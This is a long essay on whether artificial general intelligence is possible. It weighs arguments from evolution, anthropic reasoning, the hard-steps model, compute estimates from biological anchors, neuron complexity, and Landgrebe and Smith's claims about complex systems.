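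Both arguments depend on the premise that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. The fact that humans evolved doesn't establish this, because every intelligent species will find that it evolved, however unlikely intelligence is. If the premise is false, neither argument gives a reason to expect AGI soon, but AGI could still be possible in principle.

### Can people make something as intelligent as themselves?

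If natural selection produced human minds, then a process with no mind and no understanding can produce general intelligence. So two objections that some people raise can't be general rules: that a mind can't make anything as intelligent as itself, and that nobody can build what they don't understand. Anyone who says these rules apply only to makers with minds has to explain why having some intelligence would make the job harder.

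The best-known version of the objection is about programs and comes from Ada Lovelace. She wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950) replied that machines often surprised him. He thought people miss this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. But a programmer can write rules without knowing what follows from them.

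In an interview published by Mind Matters (2022), Robert Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University, accepts that programs give unexpected results but attributes them all to the programmer's creativity. He argues that a program can't go beyond that creativity, so AI will never write AI that is better than itself.

Marks seems to confuse what a program can do with who deserves the credit. An AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which nobody had managed to prove before, including the people who built the system. If that proof still counts as a product of the system's makers' creativity, then Marks's limit doesn't stop AI from doing things its makers can't do, which could include writing better AI.

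The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord gives a more mathematical version of the argument. An ordinary computer can solve only computable problems, and no computation it performs can turn it into a machine that solves others. Bringsjord concludes that ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. He also holds that humans can already do things ordinary computers can't, so AI can't match human intelligence either.

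Chalmers replies that intelligence in the ordinary sense doesn't depend on which problems are computable for a system. If human brains are equivalent to ordinary computers, then so are the brains of mice, yet there is an enormous range of intelligence between a mouse and Einstein, and nothing suggests that Einstein was near the top. If human brains do exploit some non-computable process, that process exists in nature, and engineers might be able to exploit it too.

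Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected that designing a system with greater than human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers answered that artificial evolution and machine learning may reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one, so people using these methods wouldn't need to understand themselves first. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec similarly proposed developing robots in small steps, roughly following the history of animal nervous systems, and thought this would require "no great theories or insights".

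Developers often can't say how their language models work, which partly supports Chalmers and Moravec here. Still, understanding a problem lets people rule out most of the wrong answers in advance. Without that understanding, they may need a huge number of trials, or huge amounts of data and computing power. A lack of understanding could therefore delay AGI for a long time without making it impossible.

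### People who deny the first premise

The reply from evolution assumes that physical processes alone produced the human mind, which some people reject. Cartesian dualists, for example, think the mind isn't physical but still affects the brain and body. People who believe in God can accept the assumption if they think God produced human intelligence through the ordinary workings of nature.

Someone who thinks a superintelligent designer guided evolution rejects Chalmers's first premise, but their view implies that somebody has already made a general intelligence on purpose. To argue that AGI is impossible, they would have to show that the designer had abilities or ingredients that people will never have.

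Turing considered the theological objection that no animal or machine can think, because thinking is a function of the immortal soul and God has given souls only to men and women. He rejected all of this, but tried to answer in theological terms anyway. He argued that an all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant, perhaps once a mutation had given it a suitable brain, and could do the same for a machine. The machine's builders would no more be usurping God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children.

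*God, souls, and Turing* argues that the theological objection is much stronger than Turing supposed. The objector can still reply to Turing that God could give a machine a soul but never would. The history of evolution can't refute that reply, because it is a claim about God's intentions.

Marks relies more on computer science. Marks (2022) argues that a task nobody can express as an algorithm isn't computable, and he thinks people do many such things. In *The Software of the Gaps* (2022) he lists love, understanding, creativity and consciousness among the things AI can't duplicate. He links his view to evolution in his Mind Matters interview, where he says a materialist has "no other place to go than artificial general intelligence". But Marks is a Christian who believes there is something beyond the brain, and he cites out-of-body experiences as evidence. In a letter offering to give lectures,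 Marks (2026) still holds that AI will never have emotions, creativity or understanding, and adds near-death experiences and discoveries in neuroscience as evidence that the mind is more than the brain.

The reply from evolution doesn't work against Marks's view, because it assumes that a physical process produced the human mind, which he denies. He thinks that what machines lack didn't come from biology, so he isn't really making the argument from biological origin either.

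To show that AGI is impossible, Marks would have to defend two other claims. One is that something non-physical contributes to what people can do, as well as to what they experience. Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can solve certain well-defined problems, but he later pointed out that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect is free of such limits. Marks counts Penrose as an ally, yet the non-computable processes Penrose has in mind are physical, which shows that a materialist need not think the mind is computable. And if out-of-body experiences were what they seem to be, they would suggest that some perception can happen without a brain, not that brains or machines can't perceive by themselves.

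Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence that non-physical processes change how people behave. He doesn't think the question is entirely settled. He adds that even if such processes exist, people might be able to emulate them or create them artificially.

Marks's argument also requires that no machine could get the same results without the non-physical ingredient. If understanding and creativity, as he means them, affect how well people perform, there should be tasks that people can do but machines never can. If they don't, a machine could lack both and still match people at nearly every cognitive task.

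## How hard evolution's success shows the problem to be

Both of Shulman and Bostrom's arguments depend on the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Our existence can't establish that, because even if intelligence rarely evolved, any observers would find themselves where it had. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find prey. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, most civilisations would live on planets where no animal had it, and we would expect to be among them. Finding sonar on Earth is therefore some evidence that it isn't that hard to evolve. But we can't reason the same way about intelligence, because no civilisation lives on a planet where it never evolved.

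This is so even in Shulman and Bostrom's "hard" scenario, where only one planet with life in 10<sup>1000</sup> produces intelligence. That scenario needs a universe far larger than the part astronomers can observe, which has roughly 10<sup>24</sup> stars, far too few to expect even one success. But on some cosmological theories, the whole universe is infinite.

The selection effect weakens the inference that intelligence was easy to produce, but human intelligence still proves that intelligence is possible. Someone who has only met lottery winners knows that people can win, but not what the odds are. Even if evolution needed luck to produce intelligence, engineers might not, because they can study brains that already exist.

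The physicist Brandon Carter described the effect in 1983, and people still disagree about it. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) sets out his reasoning about the origin of life using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. We were certain to find life on Earth whether life starts easily or hardly ever, because otherwise we wouldn't be here to look. Evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses favours neither, so finding life on Earth doesn't change the probability that life starts easily.

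Daniel Whitmire objects that we should ask how likely the evidence was before it came about. A prisoner who survives a firing squad couldn't have observed his own death, but he can still conclude that the marksmen probably meant to miss. How likely the evidence was seems to depend on what we take it to be. In a large enough universe, life was nearly certain to arise somewhere, whether or not it starts easily. But it was much more likely to arise on this particular planet if it does start easily.

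### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers have two main proposals for handling such cases. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from their reference class, a group of observers they belong to, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), observers should also treat their own existence as favouring hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do, other things being equal.

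Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1000. Someone who knows all this finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms.

- Under SSA, she should think heads and tails equally likely until she learns her room number. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails. So she should now think heads 100 times as likely as tails, which gives it a probability of 100/101.
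- Under SIA, she should start out thinking tails 100 times as likely, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Her room number then favours heads by the same factor, so she ends up at 50/50.

Suppose a universe has a million planets with life, and we start with two equally likely hypotheses. If intelligence is easy to evolve, 100,000 of the planets produce a civilisation. If it is hard, only ten do. Under SSA, with evolved civilisations as the reference class, our existence doesn't favour either hypothesis, because every member of the class finds that intelligence evolved on its planet whichever is true. The odds therefore stay even. Under SIA, the odds shift by 10,000 to 1 towards the easy hypothesis because it implies 10,000 times as many civilisations, and its probability rises to 99.99%.

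With Shulman and Bostrom's figures, SIA favours the non-hard scenario by a factor of around 10<sup>1000</sup>. They point out that even if other evidence made the hard scenario a trillion trillion times as likely as the non-hard one, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't hard to evolve. It is odd to be this confident about biology without examining any biological evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any nonzero chance to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are.

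SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, though, because it counts only observers who see what we see. Our planet is 4.5 billion years old, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, fewer civilisations would find themselves on a planet this old, and an earlier one might have colonised Earth before we appeared. SIA also makes it more likely that we live in a computer simulation, since advanced civilisations might create far more simulated observers than ever evolved. A fairly small number of civilisations could then produce nearly all the observers like us. For these reasons, Shulman and Bostrom think SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

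SSA makes the answer depend on details of Earth's history that our existence didn't guarantee, such as the evolution of sonar. If we thought it equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets like ours have sonar, finding it here should make us think the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence wasn't hard to evolve, while SSA gives a mixed picture, with perhaps moderate support from how often and when intelligence evolved.

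### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Any civilisation will find at least one highly intelligent lineage on its planet, its own, but it won't necessarily find clever animals on distant branches of the tree of life.

Intelligence has evolved independently in several lineages on Earth. Octopuses, Moravec's example, last shared an ancestor with humans, a tiny wormlike creature, at least 560 million years ago, yet they developed good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours more than 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

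Birds would be weaker evidence if they and mammals had inherited the circuits for intelligence from a shared ancestor. Biologists disagreed about this for decades, as Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that circuits in a region of the bird brain resembled those of the mammalian neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that handles reasoning and language. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a shared ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos, found that the bird region and the neocortex grow from different areas, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

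Studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) compared chicks, geckos and mice, tracking when and where neurons formed in the embryo and which circuits they joined. The bird and mammal circuits had similar structures and functions, but their neurons formed at different times and in different brain regions. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. A team at Heidelberg University also found that birds and mammals build similar circuits from different types of cell.

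The separation isn't complete. Quanta Magazine reports that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop, and that the neurons that inhibit other neurons are much the same in birds and mammals. Still, the later stages seem to have happened at least twice. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, crows and parrots, whose brains weigh 1 to 25 grams, perform about as well on cognitive tests as chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams.

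Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing that evolved repeatedly. Barton and Barrett (2025) argue in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that psychologists look in animals for abilities they know from humans, such as planning and self-control, and treat an animal's body and senses as a distraction. They note that people ask whether crows are like apes but never whether humans are like crows. Researchers still disagree about whether a crow that picks out a tool for later represents its future needs at all.

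This is a good reason not to rank species on a single scale. But the argument about AGI depends only on the more modest claim that evolution repeatedly turned simple nervous systems into brains that can learn a lot and solve new problems. Barton and Barrett accept that animals behave in complicated and adaptive ways but dispute the explanation.

A bigger problem is how much the animals still have in common. Shulman and Bostrom point out that they all inherited neurons, which by their account evolved only once. The wormlike ancestor might also have happened to have some less visible trait that was essential. For example, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. The animals also shared a planet, so an unusually favourable geology or climate could have helped all of them.

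No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the brains of octopuses and crows might be dead ends, like chess programs that beat people at chess but couldn't easily be extended to other tasks. Humans may also have prevented rivals from appearing by occupying the niche of dominant tool-user and driving other species extinct. In that case, most civilisations would find themselves alone on their planet even if human-level intelligence evolves quite easily from a crow-like animal.

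Shulman therefore thinks the animal evidence leaves three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve once simple nervous systems exist. There may have been a hard step between clever animals and humans. Or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend.

### What the timing suggests

Carter noticed that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. The time intelligence typically takes to evolve has no obvious connection with how long stars last, so he expected it to be either much shorter or much longer than a star's lifetime. If it were much shorter, humans should have appeared when the Earth was younger. He concluded that it is much longer, and that intelligence evolves only on rare, lucky planets, usually late in their habitable period.

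In Carter's model, evolution has to pass through a few "hard steps", each expected to take a large fraction of the habitable period or longer. His candidates for these steps were the genetic code and a "final breakthrough in cerebral development", according to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026).

The economist Robin Hanson used an example about locks to show what we can infer from the timing of such steps. Someone has an hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Hardly anyone finishes, and we hear only from those who do. They will have opened the two easy locks quickly and spent about the same time on each of the other three, perhaps 15 or 20 minutes. The same would be true if one of those three took a million years on average. So we can use the timing to estimate how many hard steps there were, but not how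 hard they were.

The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. Among the planets that complete all of them within a habitable period *T*, the last step therefore comes on average at *nT*/(*n* + 1). If there were one hard step, humans would be expected to appear halfway through the period, and if there were four, four-fifths of the way through.

Carter's figures suggested one or two hard steps. Scientists now expect Earth to become uninhabitable long before the Sun dies, perhaps in a billion years. Humans therefore appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, which fits four steps best. A much larger number is unlikely. With seven steps, intelligence would evolve as early as it did on Earth on only about 21% (0.8<sup>7</sup>) of the planets where it evolves at all.

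Under the model, hard steps should also be spread fairly evenly over the habitable period. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If most of the hard steps came much earlier, building an AI should be easier, because engineers already have electricity and computers and don't have to invent photosynthesis or the complex cell.

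Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) that there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them are broadly similar, as the model predicts.

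But an event that happened only once was not necessarily improbable. Other lineages may have made the same breakthrough and died out without leaving a trace, or the first to make it may have taken up all the available space. It may also have destroyed the conditions that made the breakthrough possible. For example, life probably began in an environment without oxygen and later added oxygen to the air.

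Mills and colleagues propose that humans appeared late because Earth had to change before it could support them. Long-term human settlement needs at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the air didn't reliably reach that until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through Earth's history so far. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

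*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) defends a version of the model that allows for delays in which no further hard step could occur. Oxygen took roughly half a billion years to build up after photosynthesis began to produce it, and complex cells took over a billion more to transform the planet. Including 1.5 billion years of such delays lowers the best estimate from four hard steps to two or three. Watson counts the origin of humans as one of these steps because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years.

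This last step matters most for AGI, and the evidence about it is the weakest. No technological species appeared during 400 million years with enough oxygen, so low oxygen can't explain that wait. But a single wait of that length doesn't show that the typical wait is many billions of years. Mills and colleagues add that most of the abilities behind human technology, including tool use, communication and learning from earlier generations, also exist in other species.

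Astronomers may be able to test the two views by looking for oxygen on planets around other stars. Watson expects it to be very rare, while Mills and colleagues expect it to be common. However, we would learn mainly about photosynthesis from the result, and little about brains.

Even if the step to human intelligence was hard for evolution, it might not be hard for engineers. Better brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so natural selection often works against them. An AI company can still develop a more capable system that uses more energy, because it can pay for the electricity.

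### The cost of rerunning evolution

To estimate how much computation it would take to rerun evolution, Shulman and Bostrom count the neurons a simulation would have to include. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, there would be about 10<sup>24</sup> insect neurons. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10<sup>25</sup>.

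The next figure is the computation per neuron, in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second). A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOPS, and a realistic model of its electrical activity takes 1,200,000. More detailed models take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the realistic one. Models that treat groups of neurons together could need 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple model, or as little as 1 FLOPS per neuron.

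Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer would have to run 10<sup>9</sup> times faster than real time. The computing power required is therefore 10<sup>25</sup> neurons × FLOPS per neuron × 10<sup>9</sup>.

| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for the whole simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons together, cheapest case | 1 | 10<sup>34</sup> |
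| Very simple | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> |
| Realistic electrical activity | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Most detailed | about 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>44</sup> |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end looks a thousand times too low and should be 10<sup>34</sup>. Reaching 10<sup>31</sup> would require simulating each neuron with only about one operation every 17 minutes. They may have counted the reduction in computation from simpler neuron models twice.

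The correction strengthens their conclusion. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10<sup>31</sup> FLOPS would take almost exactly a century, reaching 10<sup>34</sup> about 120 years, and reaching 10<sup>44</sup> nearly 190.

A project to evolve intelligence on computers could use far less computation than replicating natural evolution would. Evolution repeatedly produces mutations that have always been lethal, and much of natural selection acts on things like the contest between parasites and immune systems. Engineers could select for intelligence alone. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, this could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the project could be anywhere from hopeless to feasible.

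The estimate also leaves out some of the computation required. It covers brains but not the environment they live in, which evolution didn't have to simulate. An abstract environment might be enough, but simulating a natural one down to its microscopic physics would be infeasible. All of this assumes the non-hard scenario. If intelligence needed extraordinary luck to evolve, a simulation of one planet would almost certainly fail, and people would have to simulate vast numbers of planets.

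### Biological anchors and the largest models

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used similar figures to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. As Epoch AI explains, she treated the brain as a proof of concept and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. She gave six possible answers, known as biological anchors. The evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. The lifetime anchor is based on the computation one person's brain does as they grow up.

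Cotra's evolution anchor was about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, a total number of operations rather than a rate. A year at 10<sup>34</sup> FLOPS is about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, so the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range agrees well with her figure. For the lifetime anchor, CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, gives Cotra's median as about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. She gave that anchor a weight of only 5% in her forecast, and one reason to doubt it is that human-made things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Ahuja and Schmidt point out in a review of the evolution anchor that all of these estimates were for AI designed with the methods of 2020.

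AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use, and there are no reliable figures for the largest models of 2026. Outside estimates for the largest models of 2025 were around 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A million chips that each sustained 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS for 100 days would do about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, and it seems unlikely that any training run in 2026 went far beyond that. So the largest models have probably come within a factor of ten or so of the lifetime anchor, but they remain about 13 orders of magnitude short of the evolution anchor.

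These models can already do a wide range of intellectual work, so a system can evidently become broadly capable with far less computation than evolution used. The comparison makes them look somewhat more efficient than they are, because they learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution produced. The lifetime anchor also leaves out evolution's computation, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped.

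The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the resources biology uses for intelligence are weak evidence of what engineers will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that AGI would arrive when computers could draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the totals to match, because evolution and engineering use resources so differently. According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page on the dispute, he did suggest that the right anchor for training lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. By Cotra's figures, that range spans 13 orders of magnitude.

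In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the anchors, but thinks they can still put limits on when transformative AI is likely to arrive. Shulman similarly treats evolution as an upper bound on how hard the problem is. Some things, such as making fire, flying faster than sound and splitting atoms, are far easier for people than for evolution, because people can plan and use theories. The bound depends on the premise that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

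Yudkowsky's objection also supports Chalmers's reply to Plotnitsky: even if nobody could repeat a search of a billion years, a cheaper method might work.

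## The argument from the brain's complexity

Even a cheaper method than evolution's would have to produce something that can do what a brain does, and many people think the brain is too complex for that. "Complex" can mean at least three things:

- Something can have many parts. A glass of water contains about 10<sup>25</sup> molecules, far more than the number of neurons in all human brains put together.
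- Its shortest complete description can be long. The first million digits of pi look random, but a short program can print them. A million digits from a ten-sided die almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself.
- Its behaviour can be hard to predict. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, has two moving parts and obeys simple equations. But if someone releases it from a very slightly different position, it soon swings in a completely different way.

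The brain is probably complex in all three senses, and each suggests a different obstacle to AGI. The brain might have too many parts to reproduce, a design too long to write down, or behaviour too unpredictable to model.

### How much does one neuron do?

The usual figures for the human brain are 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) gives both figures and notes that a network of that size seems within reach of computer hardware. NVIDIA's Blackwell processor, from 2024, already has 208 billion transistors, more than twice the brain's number of neurons.

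Unlike a transistor, which is only a switch, a neuron is a living cell, and the reviewer points out that a single neuron has 100,000 types of RNA molecule. Nobody can yet model the behaviour of the roundworm *C. elegans*, although it has only 302 neurons and biologists have mapped all their connections.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried to measure how complicated one neuron's behaviour is. They started with a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex. Like a real neuron, the simulated neuron receives signals all along its branches and sometimes fires a brief electrical pulse. They fed it varied patterns of input and trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire.

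They first tried this with a textbook model of a neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit (one artificial neuron between input and output) could imitate it. The realistic neuron was much harder to imitate. Ordinary networks failed, and the one that worked had seven layers of 128 units each. When this network was given a millisecond in which the neuron fired and one in which it didn't, it gave the first a higher probability of firing in 99% of cases.

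The published version (2021) gives a range of five to eight layers. The extra layers were needed mainly because of NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapses whose effect depends on nearby activity on the same branch. Without them, one hidden layer was enough.

People sometimes cite this result to show that a neuron is worth hundreds of artificial ones. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the Hebrew University's brain research centre, gives a figure of 600 to 900. But the number depends heavily on the type of network. The original network had about 10 million adjustable numbers. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed a network with slowly fading memories, more like a neuron's own, that matched the same simulated neuron with about 53,000. A version with branches needed only 8,000.

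The number also depends on how exact the imitation has to be. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the original network came close to its best performance with only four layers. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes work from 2003 in which two layers were enough to predict a neuron's average firing rate, without the exact timing. However, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that human neurons are harder to imitate than rat neurons. All these networks imitated simulations, and real neurons may do things the simulations leave out.

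If every neuron in a human brain needed its own 8,000 numbers, imitating them all would take about 700 trillion. At 10 million each, the total would be over a thousand times larger. Copying a brain neuron by neuron could therefore take a great deal of computing power, but that isn't evidence that machines can't do what neurons do. Beniaguev and colleagues' network reproduced most of their simulated neuron's behavior and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation.

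An AGI might not have to copy individual neurons. Davison and Appukuttan (2022), in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, point out that brain models in which one equation stands for hundreds of thousands or even millions of neurons have helped explain how activity is coordinated across the brain. These models run on an ordinary desktop computer, but they don't think, so they don't show how much detail thinking requires.

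### How long is the brain's design?

Something with trillions of parts can still have a fairly short description. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome comes to about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, less than many films take up on a phone. People can't inherit more information than that about the brain's design through their DNA, which also has to cover the rest of the body.

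The genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. Even a single bit for each of 100 trillion synapses would come to 12,500 gigabytes, nearly 17,000 times the genome's capacity. So genes must mostly supply rules for how neurons grow, connect and learn, while experience and chance settle the details. AI developers do something similar when they write a fairly short training program and let the data determine billions of weights.

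The inventor Ray Kurzweil used this calculation in 2010 to argue that people could understand the brain's design. He estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 million bytes and that about half of that, equivalent to a million lines of computer code, concerned the brain. The biologist PZ Myers replied on his blog that the genome contains instructions for making proteins and for when to make them, not a blueprint. A brain develops from these instructions only because vast numbers of cells interact with one another and with their surroundings, and nobody can work out the result by reading the DNA. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to build a brain by reading DNA, and that he was using the genome's size only to set an upper limit on how much information the design could contain before the brain starts to learn.

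Myers is right that how long a description must be depends on who or what reads it. "Make a white sauce" is a complete recipe for a cook, but not for someone who has never seen a stove. A genome relies on a working cell to read it and on chemistry to fold the proteins. A program that grew a simulated brain from DNA would have to include the cell and the chemistry, so it could be much longer than the genome.

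Kurzweil's more limited point still holds, though. The machinery in a human egg cell is much like that in a mouse's, so it probably contains little of what makes people more intelligent than mice. The environment adds a lot of information after birth, but an AI can also learn from an environment or from data.

The calculation is a good reply to someone who thinks the design of a general intelligence must be too long to write down, but it doesn't make such a design easier to find. Even a short design can be hard to find, just as a thief could spend weeks trying to guess a safe's six-digit combination.

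### Birds, aircraft and brains

Many people reason that because the brain is intricate and poorly understood, intelligence must require such intricacy. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this is a mistake, because evolution would have made brains intricate even if intelligence didn't require it. He is answering people who think powerful AI is far off, but his argument also applies to the claim that it is impossible.

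Kokotajlo thinks our brains would look exactly as they do now even if a very simple neural network, ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long, would be generally intelligent. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth even more dangerous, so evolution would favour any trick that got the same ability from fewer neurons. A childhood ten times longer would give predators more opportunities, so evolution would favour instincts that reduce the need for learning. Evolution acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations in any case, so refinements can keep accumulating without extra resources. Much of the brain's intricacy may also exist to make animals want food and mates, rather than to make them clever.

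If the brain would look complex whether or not a simple design could produce intelligence, its complexity is very little evidence that intelligence requires a complex design.

Birds are his main example. When the Wright brothers began their work, nobody properly understood how buzzards soar without flapping, and there is still no comprehensive theory of flapping flight. The Wrights still managed to fly, using fixed wings and propellers. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

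Kokotajlo also had an assistant collect the power-to-weight ratios of old engines. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the ratio of bird muscle. He concludes that engine power did more than insight to determine which decade people first flew, because even a clumsy design will fly with a powerful enough engine. He suspects that the size of a neural network and the length of its training play the same role in AI, since more of both makes it easier to find a design that works.

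He accepts that some arguments from the brain's features could be sound. They would have to show that AI needs a certain feature, and that people won't find a way to provide it soon after they can train large enough networks. For instance, people learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do. Perhaps an AI couldn't run a company without learning that efficiently, because the world would change before it had enough experience. And perhaps neither larger networks nor a computer search for better designs would close the gap. That would be a good argument that powerful AI is far off. To show that AGI is impossible, someone would have to argue that people will never close the gap, which is much harder.

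However, the comparison with flight could fail. An aeroplane matches a bird at little besides flying, but an AGI has to match people at nearly every cognitive task, so it might need many more of the brain's mechanisms than an aeroplane needs of a bird's. The Wrights could also test a wing in a wind tunnel, whereas researchers have no agreed test for general intelligence.

Flight may also be an unusually favourable case. Engineers still can't build a machine that copies itself from soil, air and sunlight, as plants do. Kokotajlo himself considers flight weak evidence about timing and would like someone to study other attempts to engineer what evolution had already produced.

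Finally, the brain's intricacy is evidence that intelligence requires intricacy, but only slight evidence, because brains were very likely to be intricate even without such a requirement and certain to be with it. These are reasons to doubt that AGI will be as easy to achieve as flight, but not to think it is impossible.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) bases its case on unpredictability. Jobst Landgrebe runs a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones. In *ChatGPT* (2023), Smith treats laptops and factory assembly lines as simple, however many parts they have, because a machine can predict what they will do. His examples of complex systems are the Earth's weather and the traffic in Istanbul.

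Set out step by step, the argument that Rapaport attributes to them is:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can have such a model of a complex system.
5. Therefore, AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019) had made a similar argument about conversation in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that an AGI would have to be able to hold a conversation, but that computers can only run mathematical models, and no mathematical model can capture human dialogue. They thought people's conversations vary too much for anyone ever to collect enough of them to train a machine, and pointed out that much of what people mean never appears in their words. Machines have since become far better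 at conversation.

#### Non-ergodic and non-Markovian systems

Complex systems are supposedly beyond mathematics partly because they are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give the example of an undisturbed bottle of water. Over time, each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so following one molecule for long enough would give the same picture as looking at all of them at a single moment. If somebody shakes or heats the bottle, the molecules stop behaving ergodically.

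They also use a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But someone who wins one round and loses the next ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what she started with, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the typical player has 52 cents after 100 rounds, while the expected average is about $13,150 because a very few players become enormously rich.

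A process is Markovian if what happens next depends only on the present state. Snakes and ladders is Markovian because a player's next square depends only on her current square and the roll of the die. Conversation is not Markovian, since a request like "The usual, please" makes sense only to a waiter who remembers earlier visits. Landgrebe and Smith say that processes in the brain and the global climate are not Markovian either.

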